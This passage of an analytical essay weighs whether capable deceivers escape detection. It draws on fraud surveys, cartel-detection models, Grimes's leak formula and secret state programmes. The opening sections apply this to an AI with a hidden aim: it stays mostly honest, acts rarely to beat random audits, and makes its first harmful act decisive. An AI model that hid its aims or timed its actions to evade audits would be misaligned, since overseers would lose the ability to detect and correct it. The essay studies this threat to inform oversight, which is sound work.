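An AI with a hidden aim could be in the same position for most of its working life. If it writes good code and accurately reports its test results, the records will match what it says because the events really happened. This also weakens Goertzel's argument that faking good values takes more computing power than having them. An AI that wants its overseers' trust can mostly just do its job well, with extra work only when the job conflicts with its aim. Goertzel's argument largely holds if such conflicts arise every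 day, but the pretence takes very little extra computing power if they arise once a year.

Human conspirators benefit from something similar. In *Conspiracy Theories*, David Deutsch (2003) argues that every lie, secret meeting and secret message risks exposure, so conspirators do best when honest people support their stated aims without knowing the real ones. In public, the conspirators then behave exactly like their honest supporters. Deutsch concludes that a theory positing such a conspiracy explains nothing, since we would see the same behaviour without one. But for the same reason, a real one would be hard to find.

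### Acting on the aim leaves traces

A deceiver's motive can do harm only if it eventually changes what the deceiver does, and actions leave evidence. Deutsch makes this point about political conspiracies, whose hidden actions must somehow lead to a visible result, such as a war or a major change in the law, that takes many people to bring about.

A deceiver's chance of escaping random audits depends on how often it has to act. Suppose an AI completes 10,000 tasks and auditors examine a random 2 percent of them, recognising any sabotage in those they examine. If the AI sabotages five tasks, it has about a 90 percent chance of escaping. If it sabotages 100, its chance falls to 13 percent. An aim that requires many small harmful acts is therefore much riskier to pursue than one that requires a few.

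Barnett and colleagues expect many such acts before an AI could do anything catastrophic. They think AIs will go through a long middle period in which they can resist control in some situations but not others, as a company like Microsoft can, and that people will see problems and correct them. This is plausible if the AIs act whenever they have a small opportunity, but the AI Bostrom describes would let small opportunities pass. If its first harmful act is also the decisive one, the trace will appear only after overseers can no longer stop the AI.

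### Where the two views part

If this view is right, skilled deceivers should last a long time, and their risk of exposure should stay flat or fall as people come to trust them. Many of them should pass many tests. When one is exposed, it should usually be because a confederate talked or because of luck, such as an investigation into something else. An AI without confederates would be exposed only by luck, unless its overseers had better methods than those that work on people.

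A mixture of clumsy and skilled deceivers would also produce a falling rate of exposure. Better tests are estimates of how many deceptions nobody ever finds, and cases in which someone checked a deceiver repeatedly and found nothing. Human cases are relevant to the first five questions below, but the last two depend much more on what AI systems are like.

| Question | Large lies collapse | A capable deceiver can last |
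|---|---|---|
| How does the risk of exposure change with time? | It rises as false statements accumulate | It stays flat or falls |
| How many lies does a hidden aim require? | Many, because the aim affects everyday work | Few, because most of the work is honest |
| What do known failures show? | That big lies are hard to keep up | Little about the lies nobody has found |
| What usually starts the discovery? | Someone notices a contradiction | Someone talks, or the deceiver is unlucky |
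| How reassuring is a long record of good behaviour? | Very, because a faker would have slipped | Not very, if a skilled faker rarely slips |
| Would an AI reveal bad aims before it could hide them? | Yes, through clumsy early failures | Perhaps not, if it learns to hide them quickly or acquires them late |
| Would traces of harm appear in time? | Yes, because serious harm takes many steps | Not if the first harmful step is decisive |

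## How long frauds and cartels last, and how many are never found

Records of workplace fraud and price-fixing show how long hundreds or thousands of cases lasted, so they offer a partial test of whether deceptions become riskier or safer with age. Economists have also used them to estimate how many cases are never found.

### How long workplace frauds last

Frauds in the ACFE survey had run for a median of 12 months when someone detected them. The median was 18 months in the 2016 edition and has stayed at 12 since 2022. Falsified company accounts lasted a median of 24 months, false expense claims 18, billing schemes 14, and thefts of cash kept on the premises 9.

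Frauds also last longer when the culprit is more senior. Those by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. The median loss was $475,000 for frauds by owners and executives, against $50,000 for those by employees. The survey doesn't explain the gap in duration, but a likely reason is that senior people can override the controls meant to stop them. More than half of all the frauds happened because the organisation lacked internal controls or someone overrode them.

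These figures may overstate how long a typical fraud lasts, because each examiner described the largest case they had investigated, and losses grow with time. Frauds that ended within six months cost a median of $40,000, while those that ran for more than five years cost $1.1 million. A few last far longer. Dyck and colleagues mention Olympus, a Japanese company that spent two decades hiding a $730 million loss dating from 1990.

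### Whether older frauds are safer

The hazard rate at each age follows from the survey's table of durations. Of every 100 frauds, 33 ended within six months, so the hazard rate for that period was 33 percent. In the next six months, 23 of the remaining 67 ended, a hazard rate of 34 percent.

The survey groups cases lasting more than two years by whole years, so the yearly figure has to be converted to a half-yearly rate. Of the 22 frauds that reached their third year, 13 (59 percent) survived it. That is equivalent to a survival rate of 77 percent in each half-year (0.77 × 0.77 = 0.59), or a hazard of 23 percent per half-year.

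| Age of the fraud | Still running at the start | Ended in this period | Hazard per half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 months | 100 | 33 | 33% |
| 7–12 months | 67 | 23 | 34% |
| 13–18 months | 44 | 9 | 20% |
| 19–24 months | 35 | 13 | 37% |
| 25–36 months | 22 | 9 | 23% |
| 37–48 months | 13 | 4 | 17% |
| 49–60 months | 9 | 4 | 25% |
| Over 60 months | 5 | not known | not known |

The dip and jump in the second year are probably due to rounding, since an examiner who isn't sure when a fraud began may write "two years". The hazard averages 29 percent per half-year over the second year. The rise in the fifth year may have the same cause. Apart from these bumps, the hazard is about a third per half-year at first and between a sixth and a quarter after two years. If the first year's rate had continued, fewer than 2 of the 100 frauds would have lasted five years, instead of 5.

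Only 11 percent of the frauds involved no attempt at concealment, and the most common methods of concealment were forging and altering documents. A fraud should therefore leave more false documents behind the longer it runs, yet there is no sign in the survey that it becomes more likely to end. This is hard to reconcile with the view that large lies are exposed by their own contradictions.

One explanation is that frauds get safer with age, because the culprit becomes more skilled and colleagues come to treat last year's false figures as normal. The other is that the old frauds were better hidden from the start, and those that were easy to detect have already been found.

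The survey's own figures on rank suggest that the second explanation could do much of the work. Assume that the risk for each rank never changes. A median of 8 months then means a 65 percent chance of ending each year, 14 months means 45 percent, and 23 months means 30 percent. Employees committed 41 percent of the frauds, managers 41 percent, and owners or executives 16 percent. Mixing the three groups in those proportions gives a result close to the real one:

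| Frauds still running, out of 100, after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACFE survey | 44 | 22 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Constant risk within each rank | 49 | 26 | 14 | 8 | 5 |

In the second row, no fraud gets safer with age. The yearly hazard still falls, from 51 percent to 40 percent, because most of the employees' frauds end early and their bosses' frauds make up more of those that remain. People of the same rank must differ too, so the risk to each fraud could rise somewhat while the overall rate falls. The table therefore neither refutes nor supports the idea that contradictions accumulate.

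A bigger problem with these hazard rates is that the survey includes only frauds that were found. If, for every 100 of those, another 200 ran for more than five years and were never found, the first year's hazard would be 19 percent instead of 56 percent, and the fifth year's would be 2 percent instead of 44 percent. Working out how risky it is to run a fraud therefore requires an estimate of how many stay hidden.

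### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Dyck and colleagues based such an estimate on the fall of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. They started from a basic rule of probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

Researchers can estimate the share of companies committing fraud by dividing the share that commit fraud and are eventually exposed, which they can count, by the likelihood of detection. If 3 percent of companies commit fraud and are exposed, and a third of fraudulent companies are exposed, then 9 percent of companies are committing fraud.

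To estimate how likely a fraud is to be detected, the economists needed a group of companies in which nearly all the frauds came out. They used the clients of Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. When the Enron scandal broke in the autumn of 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion and soon had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the books carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for frauds like Enron's.

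Dyck and colleagues counted the frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because these frauds had already begun, the extra scrutiny could expose them but not deter them.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The likelihood of detecting a fraud in normal conditions is then the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients.

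There were 353 former clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. The economists used four measures of misconduct. The percentages below follow from their published totals and ratios.

| Measure | Cases | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors exposed | 21 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 14.4% | 4.9% | 0.34 |
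| Shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud | 63 | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0.47 |
| Enforcement by the US markets regulator | 59 | 3.7% | 1.9% | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It pools the first two measures, because a new auditor is most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. From 1998 to 2005, an average of 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came out. Dividing that by 0.33 gives their headline estimate that about 10 percent of large companies are committing securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent.

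### How far to trust the one-third figure

The first assumption passes most of the tests, though Andersen's reputation makes it look doubtful. On eight measures of actual or probable misconduct in 1998–2000, Andersen's clients were not significantly worse than other companies. Other researchers had found more aggressive accounting among clients of its Houston office, so Dyck and colleagues compared companies in Texas separately and again found no significant difference. They also repeated the experiment for 2004–06, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and the gap between the two groups was no longer significant.

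Andersen had an unusually large share of its clients in communications and transport. Excluding that industry doubles the detection likelihood for frauds that auditors exposed, from 0.29 to 0.59, but hardly changes the ratio for corrected accounts. The first measure includes only seven cases at former Andersen clients, so a few companies can change the result.

The one-third figure therefore rests mainly on the 168 corrected accounts, and Dyck and colleagues say that this measure captures corrections, not fraud. They then apply the one-third figure to securities fraud, a different kind of misconduct. Using the ratio for securities fraud itself, 0.47, would lower the estimated share of guilty companies from 10 percent to 7 percent. They prefer the one-third ratio because securities fraud includes misconduct that a new auditor would be unlikely to uncover, such as hiding a price-fixing scheme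 from shareholders.

These are also alleged frauds, which the companies settled out of court. To exclude frivolous claims, the economists left out cases that judges dismissed and most that settled for under $3 million. The 10 percent are best understood as companies whose conduct could have led to a settlement of at least $3 million if it had come out.

The second assumption, that scrutiny exposed everything, is almost certainly false. By one estimate, a quarter of Andersen's clients followed their audit partner to another firm. If some frauds at former clients stayed hidden, the true detection likelihood is below a third. The Enron scandal also made regulators and auditors more alert, so the other companies faced more scrutiny than in normal times. For these reasons, Dyck and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound on detection.

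Two other possible errors would make the one-third estimate too low. Nervous new auditors may have insisted on correcting judgement calls that a calmer auditor would have let pass, which would add cases among former Andersen clients that were never really misconduct. Some frauds at the other companies may also have come out after 2003, in which case a third is the share exposed within about two years, and the share ever exposed is higher. If the scrutiny had only brought discoveries forward, former Andersen clients should have had fewer exposures than other companies in 2004–06. They had about as many, which is some evidence that it did more than that, though newer frauds may have masked a difference.

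### Other estimates of hidden fraud

Karpoff, Koski and colleagues (2020) reached a higher figure in *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation*. They trained a statistical model on companies that regulators had penalised, then estimated how many others were doing similar things. They put the figure at 22.3 percent of listed companies in an average year, with an average violation lasting 3.1 years. Given one violator and one innocent company that it hadn't seen before, the model gives the violator the higher risk score 78 percent of the time.

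Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the 22.3 percent includes any misrepresentation that regulators could penalise and isn't restricted to large companies. But this kind of model is also trained on frauds that regulators found. If the best-hidden frauds leave different traces in the accounts, the model will tend to miss them, so some selection bias remains.

Dyck and colleagues compare their result with several older estimates. In one survey, 169 finance chiefs estimated that 18 percent of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. Anastasia Zakolyukina used an economic model to estimate that 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts, with only a 6 percent chance of being detected. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in how serious a misstatement must be to count. Dyck and colleagues' estimate rises from 10 to 41 percent when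 they count all misreporting beyond clerical errors.

These numbers are imprecise, but only a large error would overturn the conclusion that many corporate frauds go undetected. Even at the top of the confidence interval around the one-third figure, more than half of them stay hidden. These companies publish accounts every quarter, outside auditors check them, and investors can make money by spotting a lie. If contradictions reliably exposed large deceptions, they should expose most frauds at companies like these.

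### What the lifespan of a cartel reveals

Cartels usually last much longer than workplace frauds. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* (Connor, 2011) puts the average cartel's life at about five to eight years, a rule of thumb that has hardly changed in a century. This average covers only cartels that authorities found, and undetected cartels may have lasted for a different length of time.

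Harrington and Wei built a simple model to find out when this matters. Each year a cartel may collapse, with probability k. If it doesn't, the authorities may discover it, with probability q. It survives the year with probability (1 − k)(1 − q), so its chance of ending is 1 − (1 − k)(1 − q), which simplifies to k + q − kq. When the chance of ending is the same every year, the average lifespan is one divided by that chance:

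average duration = 1 / (k + q − kq)

If all cartels face the same k and q, this is the average lifespan both for all cartels and for the discovered ones. Discovery and collapse both cut cartels short. Authorities discover the same fraction of the surviving cartels at every age, so the ones they find have the same mix of ages as all the cartels that end.

Even a correct average lifespan isn't enough to work out how many cartels are never found. The table shows what happens to 1,000 new cartels under two sets of assumptions. For simplicity, it assumes that authorities never find a cartel that has already collapsed.

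| | Fragile cartels, weak policing | Stable cartels, strong policing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of collapse (k) | 10% | 2% |
| Yearly chance of discovery if it hasn't collapsed (q) | 8% | 15.5% |
| Yearly chance of ending | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Average lifespan | 5.8 years | 5.8 years |
| Discovered in the first year | 72 | 152 |
| Discovered in the second year | 60 | 126 |
| Ever discovered | 42% | 88% |

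Someone with only the case files couldn't tell which column was true, because the recorded lifespans look identical. In both columns, the number of discoveries falls by 17 percent with each year of age. The right-hand column has twice as many discoveries, but we could use that to tell them apart only if we knew that 1,000 cartels had formed, and nobody knows how many real cartels form.

### When cartels differ

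Cartels differ in how likely they are to collapse and how likely they are to be detected. A cartel with many members may be harder to hold together, and industrial customers may notice a suspicious price more readily than shoppers do. Harrington and Wei show that these differences can bias estimates of how long cartels last when the estimates are based only on discovered cartels. The direction of the bias depends on whether the risk of collapse or the risk of detection varies.

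In a first hypothetical population, cartels differ only in how easy they are to discover. Each year, every cartel has a 10 percent chance of collapse, while half have a 5 percent chance of discovery and the other half have a 25 percent chance. The average lifespan of all the cartels is 5.0 years. The discovered cartels average only 4.3 years, because most of them come from the easily discovered half, which is shorter-lived.

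If cartels differ only in how stable they are, the bias goes the other way. For example, suppose every cartel has a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, and the yearly chance of collapse is 5 percent for half of them and 30 percent for the rest. The true average duration is 4.8 years, but the discovered cartels average 6.0, because the unstable ones tend to collapse before anyone finds them.

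Differences in how well deceivers hide matter most for a capable deceiver. If these are the main differences between deceivers, known cases give too low an estimate of how long deceptions last. Harrington and Wei suggest their model could apply to other illegal conspiracies, such as drug gangs and counterfeiting rings.

Harrington and Wei tried to measure the bias using 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. They started with a wide range of possible values for the average k and q and for how much each varies, then gave more weight to the values that fitted the recorded lifespans. They concluded that the average lifespan of all cartels, found or not, was probably between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. Harrington told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that he had expected a larger bias.

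The economists estimate the yearly chance of ending at 17.4 percent, with a likely range of 14 to 20 percent. The same calculation gives averages of about 9 percent each for collapse and discovery, but these are little guide to the real split, because the economists began by treating the two risks alike and the lifespans gave them almost no reason to separate them.

Harrington and Wei restricted how much k and q could vary in their model, to rule out an infinite average lifespan. This largely excludes cartels that almost never collapse and almost never get discovered. If such cartels exist, very few would appear in case files, and the finding of a small bias wouldn't apply to them.

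### Whether older cartels are safer

Harrington and Wei assume that the risk to each cartel is constant. Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, describe a common way to relax this assumption, which is to make the risk at age t proportional to t^(α − 1) and estimate α from the data. The risk rises with age if α is above 1, as it should when evidence accumulates, stays the same if α is 1, and falls if α is below 1. The ACFE's figures for frauds between one and five years old correspond to an α of about 0.8.

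Unlike workplace frauds, the American cartels show no sign of becoming less likely to end as they age. If they had a constant 17 percent chance of ending each year, their lifespans would have a standard deviation of about 5.3 years. A mixture of fragile and durable cartels would increase that figure by producing more very short and very long lives. The actual figure is 4.7 years, a difference small enough to be chance. This is roughly what we would expect if a cartel were about as likely to end in its tenth year as in its first.

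That fits neither view well. Over ten years, a cartel should accumulate more meetings, messages and odd prices, but its members should also gain experience in hiding them. The two effects may cancel out. Most cartels may also end for unrelated reasons, such as a new competitor or a quarrel over market shares.

### How many cartels escape

The best-known estimates of a cartel's chance of being caught in a given year are based on convictions. In 1991, Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard used 184 American convictions to put it at 13 to 17 percent. In 2008, Emmanuel Combe and colleagues used 86 European convictions and got about 13 percent. Harrington and Wei point out that both figures are the chance of a cartel ending for any reason, so they are at best upper limits on the chance of discovery.

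Some readers also mistook the yearly rate for the share of cartels that authorities ever catch. With a 15 percent chance of discovering each cartel every year, authorities would eventually catch them all if none collapsed first. A group of economists and professors cited the two studies in a brief to an American appeal court to support the claim that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington and Wei show that the lifespans of discovered cartels are compatible with almost any share escaping detection, from nearly none to nearly all.

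Governments rely on these estimates. Peru's competition authority sets fines by dividing a cartel's illegal profit by the probability of detection. Galano and García Oré applied Bryant and Eckard's method to Peruvian cases and estimated that probability at 18 to 31 percent a year, with a midpoint of 25 percent, which they correctly describe as an upper bound. At 25 percent, a company that gained $1 million would pay $4 million. If the right figure were 10 percent, it should pay $10 million.

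We could work out what share of cartel endings are due to discovery if we knew how often cartels collapse on their own. In Finland, cartels were legal between 1951 and 1990 and had to register. Harrington and Wei cite an estimate that only 4 percent of the legal manufacturing cartels there ended each year. If illegal American cartels had collapsed on their own at that rate, discovery would have to explain about three-quarters of their endings. That share is likely too high, because illegal cartels must operate in secret and can't sue a member who cheats, so they probably collapse more often than legal ones.

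In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) tried to avoid the problem by borrowing a method from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist can catch 100, mark them and put them back. If 10 of a later catch of 50 are marked, then about a fifth of the fish in the lake are marked, and the lake holds about 500. Companies that break cartel law more than once correspond to the marked fish. A company that the European Commission caught in 1990 and again in 1996 was still in the population between those years but was not caught. From many such histories, the method can separately estimate how likely a company is to remain in the population and how likely the authorities are to catch it in a given period.

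Ormosi concluded that authorities discover less than a fifth of cartels. He regards this as an upper bound, since companies that have never been caught are presumably no easier to catch than those that have. The estimate's main weakness is that a conviction may change how easily a company is caught again. A convicted company may hide better or attract closer attention, just as some animals avoid traps after their first capture while others keep coming back. The model's capture rate also covers only a single period, so it isn't the share of cartels that authorities ever find.

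Connor collected published opinions on the share of cartels that are detected, and most fell between 10 and 33 percent. Their agreement is weaker evidence if some of them are really yearly rates, like Bryant and Eckard's. Davies and Ormosi estimated the harm cartels do instead of counting cases, and found on deliberately cautious assumptions that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones.

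## Secret programmes and the number of people who know

A typical fraud or cartel involves few people, but governments have kept secrets known to thousands of people, sometimes for decades. Machiavelli thought a plot was almost certain to be discovered once more than three or four people knew of it. If he was right, large secret programmes should be exposed quickly, and a deceiver who acts alone should be the least likely to be caught.

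### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how fast secrets leak. He writes about science for the public. According to the University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot*, he began the work because so many believers in scientific conspiracies wrote to him.

Grimes assumes that each of the N people who know a secret has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident. He also assumes that one leak is enough to expose it. The chance that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Treating this as a constant yearly rate of failure, the chance that the secret is out by year t is:

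L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

If 1,000 people know a secret and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it per year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 9.5 percent in any one year and about 63 percent over ten years.

The result depends heavily on p, which Grimes estimated from three American scandals. One was PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme for collecting internet users' data, which Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed syphilis in Black men in Alabama without properly treating them. In the third, Frederic Whitehurst exposed unscientific methods at the FBI forensic laboratory where he worked.

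For each scandal, Grimes assumed a 50 percent chance of exposure by the date it came out. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives p = 1 − (1 − 0.693/t)^(1/N), where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Scandal | People | Years to exposure | Yearly chance that one person leaks (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

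The highest value of p, for the FBI scandal, is 60 times the lowest, for PRISM. Both lasted six years, so the difference comes entirely from the headcounts, 500 and 30,000. These numbers are very rough. The PRISM figure is the NSA's entire staff, and the FBI figure is a modern count of its forensic staff, although only 28 examiners specialised in the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. For Tuskegee, Grimes used the present-day number of officers in the US Public Health Service. He deliberately chose large numbers because they make p smaller, which favours the conspirators.

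The formula holds only if N stays the same. When Grimes considered conspiracies whose members die or leave, he mistakenly treated the number of people left at year t as the number there had been from the start. In one of his examples, 5,000 people each have a 5 in a million chance of leaking per year, and half of them go every ten years. The calculated chance that the secret had been exposed rose to 12 percent after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. A reader posting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life.

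Grimes accepted the point the same day. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, adds up the risk over the whole period as the number of people changes:

L = 1 − e^(−∫(1 − (1 − p)^N(t)) dt)

In the same example, the chance of exposure now keeps rising until it levels off at about 30 percent. The two formulas are identical when N is constant, so his main results didn't change.

### From Ultra to a conspiracy of one

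Ultra was the intelligence that Britain obtained in the Second World War by breaking enemy ciphers, including those of Germany's Enigma machine. About 10,000 people worked on it at Bletchley Park. The British public learned of it in 1974, 29 years after the war, from *The Ultra Secret*, a book by the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham.

At Grimes's lowest p, a secret known to 10,000 people has about a 4 percent chance of leaking in any year and a 31 percent chance of lasting 29 years, so Ultra's survival would be only mildly surprising. At the highest p, the chance of lasting that long is about 3 in a trillion. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether Ultra's survival was ordinary luck or extremely improbable.

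The same uncertainty affects secrets of every size except the very largest:

| People who know | Median life of the secret, lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170,000 years | 2,800 years |
| 1,000 | 170 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 years | 9 months |
| 411,000 | 10 months | 8 months |

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", which is hard to reconcile with a median survival time of 170 years. His size limits are strict because they require the chance of exposure to stay below 5 percent. At the lowest value of p, the yearly chance that any one member exposes the secret, a group of 1,257 people reaches that limit in ten years, but it would still have a 95 percent chance of staying secret for that long.

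The last row is NASA's peak workforce, which Grimes used to test the theory that the Moon landings were fake. At the highest p, 411,000 people would produce about 100 leaks a year, so the first should come within days. The formula gives eight months because it treats the chance of at least one leak in a year, which can't exceed 1, as the expected number of leaks. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) measures time in weeks, which largely removes the problem. For 714,000 drug company employees hiding a cancer cure, the yearly version gives 3.2 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure, and the weekly version gives about 56 weeks. The error makes the formula overestimate how long secrets last, so correcting it makes a giant hoax look even less plausible. The error hardly affects the 31 percent figure for Ultra.

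The first row matters more for a deceiver working alone. The model gives a lone conspirator a median of 170,000 years because it counts only leaks from people who know. Grimes says he leaves out discovery by outsiders, which would add to the risk. This omission makes little difference to his argument about very large groups, because leaks alone would expose them quickly. But a lone deceiver's risk comes almost entirely from outsiders, and the model does not include contradictions, audits or bad luck.

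### More perpetrators, same duration

Workplace frauds show how large that missing risk is. In the ACFE survey, 51 percent of frauds had a single perpetrator, and these lasted a median of 12 months. The survey covers only detected frauds, but even if most lone fraudsters escape detection, their frauds could not plausibly last anything like 170,000 years.

If each perpetrator added the same independent risk of exposure, the median fraud would last 12 months with one perpetrator, 6 with two and 4 with three. In the survey, the median was 12 months whether a fraud had one perpetrator, two, or three or more.

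Larger groups also stole faster. Frauds with three or more perpetrators cost a median of $27,000 a month, compared with $4,600 for a single perpetrator, and losses that large should be easier to notice. A likely explanation is that accomplices help conceal the theft. If one person has to approve the payments that another requests, a thief working alone must forge the approval, but two thieves in those roles don't need to. This protection may roughly offset the added risk of a leak.

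The figures suggest that the number of perpetrators is a poor guide to how long a fraud will last. They don't show that confederates pose no risk of exposure, because the survey counts only perpetrators, not colleagues who knew and said nothing, and an employee who reports a fraud may not have taken part in it.

### Who counts as knowing

Critics of Grimes's model have mostly objected to its inputs. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* criticises the selection bias in using three scandals that all came out. Grimes acknowledges that this may exaggerate how often people leak, but thinks his generous estimates of how many people knew more than offset it. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor, told nmrqip and other critics that three estimates of p were better than none.

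The headcounts are a more serious problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the count of NSA staff includes the janitors, when perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people worked on PRISM. Hagen makes the same objection about NASA and suggests that only a few hundred people might have needed to know that a Moon landing was faked.

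Inflated headcounts would have little effect on Grimes's estimates if he had inflated every one by the same proportion. Overcounting the people who knew at the NSA makes p too low, and overcounting them at NASA makes N too high, so the two errors offset each other. But nobody knows whether the proportions match. Suppose a Moon hoax needed 400 people. At Grimes's lowest p, they would keep the secret for a median of about 420 years. If only 300 people knew of PRISM, p would be 100 times higher, and the median would fall to about five years.

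In his 2021 paper, Grimes replies that dividing up knowledge can't protect a scientific conspiracy because scientists check one another's work, so everyone in the field would have to join in or be badly incompetent. But Hagen was considering cases such as a few scientists at one drug company finding a cancer cure that their managers suppress. It is hard to see why the company's other employees would know, let alone those of its competitors. Grimes's reply is stronger for a false claim that many laboratories can test. But it concerns outsiders noticing contradictions, a route to exposure that his model leaves out, so it can't justify counting those outsiders as people who might leak.

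Tuskegee is also a doubtful example of a secret. The researchers published their results in medical journals for decades. The men in the study didn't know what the doctors were doing, but any doctor who read the articles could find out. As Hagen points out, the articles made the study impossible to deny once it attracted attention, which isn't true of most alleged conspiracies.

Hagen also objects to the figure of 25 years. Grimes counts from 1947 because he holds that the study became unethical when penicillin was available and the researchers withheld it. But they had been deceiving the men since 1932, so the deception lasted 40 years. Using that figure lowers the smallest p by more than a third and raises Ultra's chance of survival from 31 to 47 percent. Hagen then argues that if 6,700 people could keep a secret for 40 years, no formula can rule out another secret of that size lasting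 as long. That is true, but one long-lived case is weak evidence of how many survive, and Hagen himself doesn't believe the figure of 6,700.

### When a leak is not enough

The assumption that one leak exposes a secret fails even in Grimes's own cases. Whitehurst's superiors ignored the hundreds of letters he wrote them over about five years. Peter Buxtun, who learned of the Tuskegee study while working for the Public Health Service, tried several times to expose it before he succeeded in 1972. Hagen writes that a group including Bill Jenkins, another Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial condemning the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and got no response.

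Others had spoken out about NSA surveillance before Snowden. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also warned about the agency's surveillance. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded where the others had failed because he brought proof.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, allows a rough check on how often people leak. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) quotes the project's official history, which records over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people. Most seem to have been accidental, and none revealed the bomb to the public. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. If the leaks happened over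 three years, that is about one leak per 260 people per year, or more than 900 times Grimes's lowest p.

So people may leak far more often than the model assumes, while very few leaks expose anything. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper described a secret town in New Mexico run by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, but could only repeat wild rumours about its purpose. A better model would separate the chance that someone talks from the chance that people with the power to act hear, understand and believe them. Grimes's p combines both chances, which is another reason to expect it to vary widely between cases.

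### Six state programmes

The table compares the Manhattan Project, Ultra and Tuskegee with three other programmes. The number of people who really knew is uncertain in every case.

| Programme | Years hidden | People who knew | What ended the secrecy | Earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–45 (3) | 130,000 employed at peak, perhaps 1,000 of whom knew it involved atoms | The US government announced it | Over 1,500 leaks; Soviet spies |
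| Ultra | 1940–74 (34, of which 29 after the war) | About 10,000 at Bletchley Park, many knowing only their own task | A former officer's book, which the government let him publish | Books in Poland (1967) and France (1973) on breaking Enigma |
| Tuskegee | 1932–72 (40) | Unknown; any reader of the published articles could have | A former employee told a journalist | The articles themselves; objections from inside and outside |
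| COINTELPRO | 1956–71 (15) | Unknown; FBI officials and agents in many cities | Burglars stole files and posted them to newspapers | Suspicions among its targets |
| Biopreparat | 1973–89 (16) | Tens of thousands employed, many with only partial knowledge | A senior scientist defected | An anthrax outbreak in 1979 |
| Crypto AG | 1970–2020 (50) | A few people in the company, plus intelligence officers | Journalists obtained a secret internal history | A salesman's arrest in 1992; press reports in the 1990s |

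COINTELPRO was an FBI campaign to disrupt American political groups, including civil rights organisations. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself, and he suspected the bureau was behind it. But the programme's exposure began only in March 1971, when eight activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. One of the stolen papers carried the unexplained word "COINTELPRO", and a television reporter, Carl Stern, went to court to find out what it meant. A large FBI investigation failed to catch the burglars, and most of them stayed anonymous until 2014, nearly three times as long as the FBI had kept COINTELPRO secret.

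Biopreparat was a network of Soviet institutes that developed biological weapons while claiming to do civilian medical research. The Soviet Union set it up about a year after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the work. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992, so the secret lasted three years longer if we count to the official admission rather than the defection.

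Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it, and they rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, on suspicion of spying. He hadn't known about the rigging, but he began asking questions in public after his release. The *Baltimore Sun* described the scheme in 1995, but many governments kept buying the machines. By the time journalists proved the story in 2020, the CIA had already sold the business. The case illustrates Coady's point that conspirators can get what they wanted before anyone exposes them.

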